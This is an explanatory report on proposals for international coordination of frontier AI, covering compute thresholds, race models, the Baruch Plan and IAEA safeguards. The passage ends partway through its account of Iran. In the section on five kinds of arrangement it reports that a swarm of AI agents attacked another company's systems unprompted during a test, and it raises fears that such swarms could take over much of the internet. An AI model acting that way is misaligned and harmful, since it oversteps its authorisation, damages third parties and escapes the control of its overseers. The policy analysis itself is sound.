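# International coordination of advanced AI research: proposals, precedents and feasibility

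## What would be coordinated, and how to judge whether it can work

International coordination of advanced AI research means any arrangement in which states jointly study, develop, inspect or limit the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from a panel of scientists that would write reports for governments to a treaty that would stop part of the field for decades.

The proposals share the premise that the dangers of advanced AI cross borders. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed to systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals or help write cyberweapons. They argued that national rules may fail even at home, since people can use, or be harmed by, systems built by foreign companies. Many researchers also worry about losing control of a system that can act on its own. It might pursue goals nobody intended, and people might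 be unable to stop it, whichever country it came from.

### How a frontier model is made

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. In a training run, computers process vast amounts of text, images and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's output. The developer then refines the model, partly with human feedback, and deploys it, often running many copies at once.

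*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute") and adds the skilled people who combine them. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

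Chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished weights are information, which is easy to copy and hard to take back. Chips are physical objects, and a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised ones, usually in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect such a site, sellers can refuse to supply it, inspectors can count the chips in it, and a handful of firms dominate chip design and manufacture. This is why so many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

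Compute thresholds become less effective over time, though. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a limit that catches only the strongest models today will miss equally strong ones later. Thresholds can also miss specialised systems that are dangerous but need little compute.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though authors set different thresholds for it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Neither term is a technical standard that an inspector could test for, which is another reason draft rules rely on counting chips and FLOP.

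### Who makes frontier models, and what one state can do alone

Private companies build frontier AI, and the leading ones are American. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on one broad index of capability and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. China's developers include large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, they are about six months behind, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

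Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download, and no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, found that in the first months of 2026 the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would delay this longer, but the next developer would likely catch up within a couple of years.

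These figures may understate what unilateral restraint can achieve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that gets much of its progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows as it closes the gap. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, though the inputs come from a scenario and have not been measured. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar but less formal argument that an American slowdown would slow Chinese labs too, because they train on the outputs of American models and buy older datasets cheaply. The United States might therefore be able to regulate without waiting for a deal.

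That is a valid objection to the slogan that nobody can slow down unless everybody does. But it only supports going slower for a time, and a worldwide halt would require much more. Other developers would still eventually build advanced AI, with its dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes a sequence that reflects this, starting with independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei also accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and got no clear answer.

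### Five kinds of arrangement

"Coordination" covers several different things that governments might do, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to another. In an early attempt to sort them, Ho and colleagues listed eight functions an international body could perform, from supporting safety research to controlling chips and other inputs, and grouped these into four model institutions. Merging some of their categories, splitting others and adding one gives five kinds of arrangement.

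Shared scientific assessment requires the least from states. Governments appoint experts to report on what AI can do and what risks it carries, much as they do for climate change through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ho and colleagues called their version a Commission on Frontier AI. They doubted whether it could build a consensus, because there was little settled science to summarise and governments would be tempted to distort the findings.

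Under common standards with inspection, states agree on how developers must test and secure their models, and inspectors check that they comply. Precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The obvious problem is that international standards take years to write, while a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

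A joint research body pools money, chips and scientists. Ho and colleagues proposed two. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced systems and widen access to them. Their AI Safety Project, modelled partly on the particle physics laboratory CERN, would work on making such systems reliable and hard to misuse. In both, researchers would need access to powerful models to do useful work, and that access might let them copy the models.

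Negotiated limits are promises not to do something a state could otherwise do. For example, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Ho and colleagues treated such agreements as a distant possibility within the work of their standards body. They belong in a separate category because they require a state to give up an advantage over its rivals, while safety standards mostly govern how developers do work they were already doing.

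An incident channel is an agreed line by which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. None of the four institutions of 2023 is an incident channel, and the need for one has since become clearer. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. A government hit by such an attack would want to know very quickly whether it was an accident or an act of war.

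### The race as a game

The table below shows the standard argument that limits cannot work. Each of two states, A and B, either restrains its AI developers or lets them race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

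*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula: a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, with ψ greater than zero. A state that pauses alone loses security as soon as its rival advances. The formula has no term for an accident that ruins both states. The argument is that governments see defeat as an immediate threat and such an accident as a later one, and much depends on whether they do.

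Now let A and B agree to restrain, and let each keep watch on the other. Suppose A cheats. With probability 1 − p nobody notices in time, and A collects 4. With probability p, B finds out, drops its own restraint, and both race for 1 each. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

and keeping the agreement is worth 3. Restraint pays if 3 > 4 − 3p, which means p > 1/3. With an even chance of detection, cheating is worth only 2.5.

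A one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because successful cheating gains a state 1 point over honest restraint, while failed cheating loses it 2. Gan's model has the same structure with different numbers (2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful cheat, 1 for a race), and there the required chance of detection is about 32%. At that threshold cheating stops being attractive, but a state that cheats anyway still goes undetected 68% of the time. A government that thinks a single successful breakout by a rival would be fatal will demand a much higher chance of detection. Gan's agreement also holds only while monitoring costs each side no more than it gains from cooperating.

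The words "in time" matter as much as p does. In Gan's example, both sides keep adding chips during a pause. At the start, a secret project would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would need less than six, so monitoring has to improve just to keep p from falling. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes near-real-time checking, so that the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects a violation. Even this would fail if a violator could do something decisive within hours.

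All of the above assumes that racing alone is a state's best outcome. But it might be worth only 2, because a state that races alone may lose control of what it builds or provoke an attack by a frightened rival. In that case, A prefers to restrain if B restrains, by 3 to 2, and to race if B races, by 1 to 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A believes that B will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so A restrains when q is above one half. Neither state wants to cheat a partner who keeps the bargain, even if p is zero, but inspection is still useful because it lets each side see that the other is keeping the bargain.

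Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a problem of mutual assurance, or a "trust dilemma". People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and losing control of the result would be as bad as losing a war. This argument works well against anyone who holds the premise, but has less force against a government that expects AI to bring steady economic and military gains rather than a sudden, decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman also give an example that is awkward for their argument, in which a state sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that its rival will build it if it doesn't. That state will build it if it rates the two outcomes as equally bad.

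Which game governments are playing therefore depends on their beliefs, which may differ. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) vary the harm from losing control, the winner's advantage, the gap between the two states and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When the feared harm is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When it is low and the states are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes, the model produces either the assurance problem or a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. However, polls and open letters are rather weak evidence of what the few officials who would make the decision believe.

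### Four questions for any arrangement

The game suggests what to ask of an agreement, whether it is a historical one or a proposal for AI.

1. Are the states that hold the technology in? The table has only two players. A third who races can undo a perfect bargain between them.
2. Can compliance be seen, and soon enough to act on? This is p, and raising it is difficult partly because inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also see military or commercial secrets.
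3. What do members gain over outsiders? An outsider enjoys the safety that others' restraint brings without paying for it, so membership has to offer something extra. Ho and colleagues suggest access to AI technology or computing resources. They also suggest import restrictions on AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from places without civil aviation certification.
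4. What follows a breach? In the game both sides go back to racing, and the threat is believable because 1 is better than 0. Sanctions are another option, but a penalty that hurts the punisher more than the breach did will deter nobody.

A scientific panel can work even if the answers to most of these questions are poor, since a government gains little by ignoring its report. An incident channel needs the holders of the technology to take part, but it needs little inspection. Limits on training are the hardest case, because a poor answer to even one question can be enough to make them fail.

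## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and international ownership of nuclear research

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed that an international body take over the mines, factories and laboratories needed to make them. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which failed within a year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI because it is a rare case in which influential people inside a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

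Atomic bombs work by fission, the splitting of very heavy atoms. Their fuel is either uranium-235, which a separation plant extracts from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium. In November 1945, three months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on such weapons. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the following month.

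Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee to prepare an American proposal. The committee passed the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three industrial executives. Their work is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

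### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to check that nobody was making them, could not work while nations ran their own uranium mines, reactors and separation plants. They had started with this plan, as the obvious one, and rejected it after some weeks. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb. An inspector at a national reactor would be looking for a hidden purpose, or for missing plutonium, in a plant that the host was entitled to run.

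Guarding a single diffusion plant (one type of separation plant) against theft by its own government would take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and somebody would have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

They also doubted that good scientists would take jobs policing and auditing, because the work is dreary. Without first-rate people, an agency would soon fall behind the field and be unable to search for factories that worked on principles its inspectors didn't know about.

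Their last argument was about rivalry. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start a secret programme of its own. If a treaty lets every nation come close to building a bomb, that suspicion never goes away, and inspectors have to contain a rivalry that the treaty itself sustains.

### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

The consultants proposed dividing the field into dangerous and safe activities and giving the dangerous ones to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only the Authority would mine and refine uranium, make plutonium, separate uranium-235 and do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually operate some power stations, with fuel leased from the Authority.

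International ownership changes what counts as a violation. A ban on nuclear weapons alone would leave uranium mining legal and forbid only its misuse, but under the plan of Barnard and colleagues, a mine opened by anyone except the Authority would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. They compared such a breach to a red light, a warning that other governments could act on without waiting for proof that the ore was going into bombs.

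In the race game, p stood for the chance of catching a cheat in time. Inspectors must find the site, with probability f, and then establish that it breaks the rules, with probability g, so p = f × g. If they would find 60% of offending sites but could prove misuse at only half of those, p is 0.3, slightly less than the one in three needed for deterrence. If the site's existence is itself the offence, g rises to 1 and p doubles to 0.6.

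But a cheat would now have to hide the whole site, which might lower f. Barnard and colleagues replied that a programme running from mine to bomb was too big to conceal, and that the Authority's geologists would know the world's uranium better than any government did. The first Soviet bomb, in August 1949, is only a partial test of this claim. It surprised most American intelligence officers, but they had no surveyors or engineers working inside the Soviet Union, as the Authority would have had.

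The plan also depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling uranium was enough to control the nuclear field.

The Authority was to do leading research itself, including on bombs. Barnard and colleagues wanted it to be the first to learn of any new route to a weapon, since advances in the science would change which activities were dangerous. They also hoped that doing research would attract people whom an agency that only did inspections could not. Many of its inspectors would visit national laboratories as colleagues with useful advice.

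A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and a token UN guard would not stop it. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations in what they called a strategic balance. If one country seized its share, others could take over theirs. The plan did not claim to make a bomb impossible, but it offered other countries warning time and a roughly equal start.

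Its weakest technical point was "denaturing", which meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel so that it would still produce power but wouldn't readily explode. The consultants admitted that a state could reverse this with a large effort. They estimated that a state diverting fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Public doubts followed at once. The US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that by 9 April General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had assembled a group of its leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing provided.

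Zaidi and Dafoe judge that later experience has not supported the idea of denaturing. The consultants had expected about half of all atomic power to come from "safe" national reactors, so without denaturing the Authority would have had to own nearly the whole industry or go back to policing national power stations.

### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch insisted on rewriting it because he did not want merely to deliver somebody else's report. His speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority, its research role and the red-light principle. It added a demand for swift and certain punishment for violations, which no country could escape by using its veto in the UN Security Council.

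Baruch also loosened the rule on ownership. The Authority would have "dominion" over uranium, and the form of its control would vary from deposit to deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as moving mining and refining to private industry, and they describe Baruch's plan as both more hawkish and friendlier to business. But Baruch still wanted the Authority to manage every plant making dangerous quantities of bomb material, and to own what those plants produced.

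Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty banning the bomb. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that states would destroy their stocks of atomic weapons within three months and pass laws against violations within six. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would advise on preventing harmful uses, while the veto would remain in place.

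| | Barnard and colleagues | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Nations keep them |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The US gives them up once controls and penalties are working | The US destroys them within three months |
| Response to a breach | Other nations act, alone or together | Agreed penalties that no veto can block | National courts, and the Security Council with its veto |

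Britain, China and Mexico praised the American plan. When Gromyko argued in July for leaving punishment to national governments, Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands listed earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. Gromyko later said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He also told a closed committee meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

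### Bombs first or controls first

The main dispute was over the order of events. On Baruch's schedule, the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory early. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have their bombs and factories and would know where the Soviet uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

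Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected to the plan. He said that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to disclose both before deciding whether to proceed.

Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs within three months, before anyone had a working way to find a Soviet one. The Americans were also sending their soldiers home while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, this was why they would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

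The American and Soviet plans each put the risk of broken promises on the other side. Neither plan had the United States give up its bombs in stages as the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspection.

Baruch inherited much of the American schedule for which he is often blamed. The consultants had already put control of uranium first because they thought nothing else would work without it, and Acheson's committee had stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Barnard and colleagues thought the rest of the timetable would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it could operate, so they left it to the negotiators. This was a natural division for technical advisers, but it meant that the most careful plan of the period gave the least guidance on timing, the question that divided the American and Soviet governments.

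### The veto, and inspectors on Soviet soil

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, including the offender if it was one of them. Baruch argued that there would be no time to reach such an agreement. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch's critics, Acheson among them, thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response was to threaten war, and the other signatories could do that whatever happened in the Security Council. The critics were probably right about military enforcement. But the threat was weaker than Baruch's language suggested, since the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

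The veto mattered much more to the Soviet government than to the United States. The United States and its allies dominated the Security Council, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling body would in practice be American. Without a veto, such a body could have provided a legal justification for an attack on the Soviet Union. Baruch had therefore made his plan depend on a major Soviet concession that would have gained the United States little. He had also told the American public that this concession was essential, which made the demand hard to drop.

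Inspection involved what Zaidi and Dafoe call a trade-off between transparency and security. The Americans wanted enough access to be sure that no secret programme existed. But inspectors with that much access would also learn where to aim bombs, and Stalin did not want foreign missions in the Soviet Union in any case.

The Soviet position on verification changed. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables from Stalin's archive. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. At the end of October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal by Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

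That was a concession in principle, but it would have left inspection under the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nobody found out how much access Stalin would have allowed.

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. According to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko stayed out of the debate from 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the proposals, and spoke again only at the last session. A US government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, dates the vote to 30 December. Ten of the Commission's twelve members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto made adoption impossible. Negotiations continued into 1948, though even Oppenheimer had lost hope by mid-1947, when he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw the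 United States from the talks.

### Bad design, bad faith or no possible bargain

The plan had design faults. Denaturing was a false hope, the fight over the veto was mostly unnecessary, and the timetable favoured the United States. But a better draft would probably have failed too. The March 1946 report, written before Baruch's additions, had no veto clause and a more flexible timetable, but it would still have sent surveyors into the Soviet Union while the United States had atomic bombs. Dropping the veto demand would have removed a good Soviet argument without giving Stalin a reason to stop building a bomb.

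There is plenty of evidence of bad faith on both sides. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. That is a late recollection by one official, but it fits the record. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the US administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise.

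The Soviet Union's work on a bomb during the negotiations doesn't prove that it was negotiating in bad faith. The United States went on making bombs too, and a government that doubts a treaty will be agreed would be foolish to wait for one. The cables show that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the wording of proposals, but Holloway points out that they may have done so to deny the Americans a political advantage, without thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

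The third explanation fits the evidence best. Both governments thought they would do better without a deal than with any deal the other might sign. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race, and expected to catch up. Many American officials thought the monopoly would last for years, so they saw little reason to trade it away. In terms of the race game, neither side preferred mutual restraint to racing, and better detection cannot make an agreement work under those conditions.

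But the American belief in a long monopoly was an avoidable mistake. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which he would not discuss, so few people could challenge his estimate. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. If Truman had believed them, he would have expected the monopoly to end soon and might have found a trade more attractive, though Stalin would still have had to agree to it.

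Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They doubt that clearer policymaking would have changed the result and look instead to much larger changes that might have, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two superpowers being equally strong. They acknowledge that their evidence is much thinner on the Soviet side than on the American side. A single case also cannot show how often such bargains fail. The conclusion that no bargain was possible is safe only for the governments and beliefs of 1946.

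*Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues more simply that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit. Gromyko did appeal to sovereignty, but the Soviet government also objected on specific military grounds that the plan would expose its uranium and laboratories to a rival that still had the bomb. A new AI treaty could address that kind of objection by putting its steps in a better order, whereas a general attachment to sovereignty would be much harder to overcome through negotiation.

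### What carries over to AI

The first lesson Zaidi and Dafoe draw is encouraging, because a proposal that would normally seem hopelessly radical became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. Some of its supporters expected little of cooperation, including Groves, who signed the letter recommending the consultants' report. They helped it become policy but quickly abandoned it when relations with Moscow worsened. Zaidi and Dafoe advise anyone building a coalition for AI controls to expect the same. They also warn against letting a few officials control, as Groves did, the information everyone else needs to make decisions.

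Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the comparison between nuclear weapons and advanced AI has limits. In 1946, people had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, and the war had made them willing to try new institutions, while the dangers of advanced AI are more theoretical. More nuclear weapons also add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe think that the great powers now understand each other better and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had.

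The Authority was meant to have clear warning of a violation, which would be hard to reproduce for AI. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and a large unlicensed data centre could be a warning sign, as an illegal mine would have been. But uranium was physically indispensable, whereas AI's compute needs keep falling, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Distributing data centres evenly among countries would not provide the same warning as distributing reactors, because a model's weights can be copied without anyone noticing, while the seizure of a reactor is visible.

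Separating safe work from dangerous work would be even harder for AI. The consultants could reserve plutonium production for an international authority and leave medical tracers to individual countries, but in a frontier model the same weights are used for both useful and harmful tasks, and the developer may not know what the model can do until after training.

Nuclear technology in 1946 and AI today differ most in who owns them. In 1946 states controlled and paid for nuclear technology, its economic value was unclear, and the plants were in a few places in one country. Truman could have offered them to the Authority without taking a business away from anyone. Private companies now build frontier AI and sell it around the world, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. Barnard and colleagues considered even compensation for uranium reserves an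 extremely difficult question. An AI authority modeled on their proposal would have to buy or seize the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies, and advocates of a single international AI project have to explain how governments would do that.

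## Nuclear inspection and arms limits as a model for an AI agency

Governments eventually adopted roughly the arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had rejected. Nations run their own reactors and uranium plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, legally requires most countries to admit the inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union built a separate system for their own arsenals, in which each counted the other's missiles.

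Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are modeled on the agency's inspections, which mostly cover countries without nuclear weapons. The hardest problem in coordinating AI is the rivalry between the two leading countries, the United States and China. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent because they limited the weapons of two rivals. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

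### How safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards combine accounting with inspections. A country without nuclear weapons signs an agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It gives the IAEA the design of each plant, in principle as soon as it decides to build one, and reports how much uranium and plutonium the plant holds, receives and ships. Inspectors compare those reports with the operator's records, count fuel assemblies and take samples for laboratory analysis.

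Nuclear material accounting works because matter is conserved. The material a plant held at the start of the year, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal what it holds at the end. In plants that handle uranium as powder or gas, some of it sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error, so the records never balance exactly. A thief who took a little at a time could hide the loss within that discrepancy.

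Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they have good reason to believe that nobody has opened it since they last measured the contents. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists some of the ways a state might deceive them, including using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

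The glossary also defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The table lists these quantities with the time a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, and the IAEA's goals for detecting that it is missing.

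| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unused compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

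According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed to convert nuclear material into weapon parts. A state that had prepared everything else could make the parts from metal in ten days, but inspectors aim to detect the diversion of metal within a month. The IAEA may relax its detection goals further for countries where it has found no sign of hidden activities.

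The IAEA's significant quantities depend partly on money. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of funds, so its members treat any change to the figures as a political question.

When inspectors suspect a breach, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the IAEA's statute requires the board to tell the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies there, and the five countries that hold it are the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

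### What each side gets from the treaty

Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts safeguards. In exchange, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb, and a promise from the five to negotiate an end to the arms race. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites these negotiations as a duty the five have yet to fulfil.

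Exporters put countries that stay outside the inspection system at a disadvantage. Groups of supplier countries keep lists of reactors, fuel and specialised equipment, and they sell these items to states that are not recognised nuclear powers only under IAEA safeguards.

The inspections are as unequal as the rest of the bargain. In the NPT's five nuclear powers, the IAEA checks only plants it selects from a list the government offers, and the government may withdraw material from the scheme. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for these countries, the agency concludes only that material in the selected plants remained in peaceful use or left the scheme under the rules. The IAEA does not count warheads in any country, and in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, it inspects only specified items.

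Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that so many governments agreed to this out of fear. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or worse, and people who believed the risk was that high would accept foreign inspectors they might otherwise have thought an expensive intrusion. Fear is surely part of the explanation, but most of the countries that signed had no realistic prospect of a bomb and gave up little.

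### Iraq's hidden plants and North Korea's exit

Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors visit the nuclear sites it had declared, chiefly a research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. It was also trying to enrich uranium in buildings it had never declared, some of them at Tuwaitha. The inspectors' job was to check the declared plants, where Iraq's accounts matched what they found. The scale of the secret programme emerged only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the country. In the notation used earlier for the Baruch Plan, f, the chance of finding an offending site, was close to zero because inspectors were not searching for undeclared sites.

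The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it reports on uranium mines and other nuclear-related work that ordinary safeguards do not cover. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. This lets the agency check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. But the protocol is a separate agreement, and a state can decline or stop applying it.

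North Korea's case is worse for the treaty, because the country built a bomb even though inspectors had found signs of a violation. In 1992 they concluded from samples that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two waste sites, announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, suspended its withdrawal, and finally left in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

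The NPT allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it states which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has kept its weapons. As in the race game, detection deters only when a believable penalty follows. North Korea could do terrible damage to Seoul with ordinary artillery, and China did not want the country to collapse.

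For an AI agreement, Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that began building one. But the remaining members would also get only four months' warning that another member was leaving.

### Iran since the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors had detected traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had failed to explain them for more than six years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement to bring the inspectors back, signed in September 2025, lasted ten weeks. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28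 February 2026.

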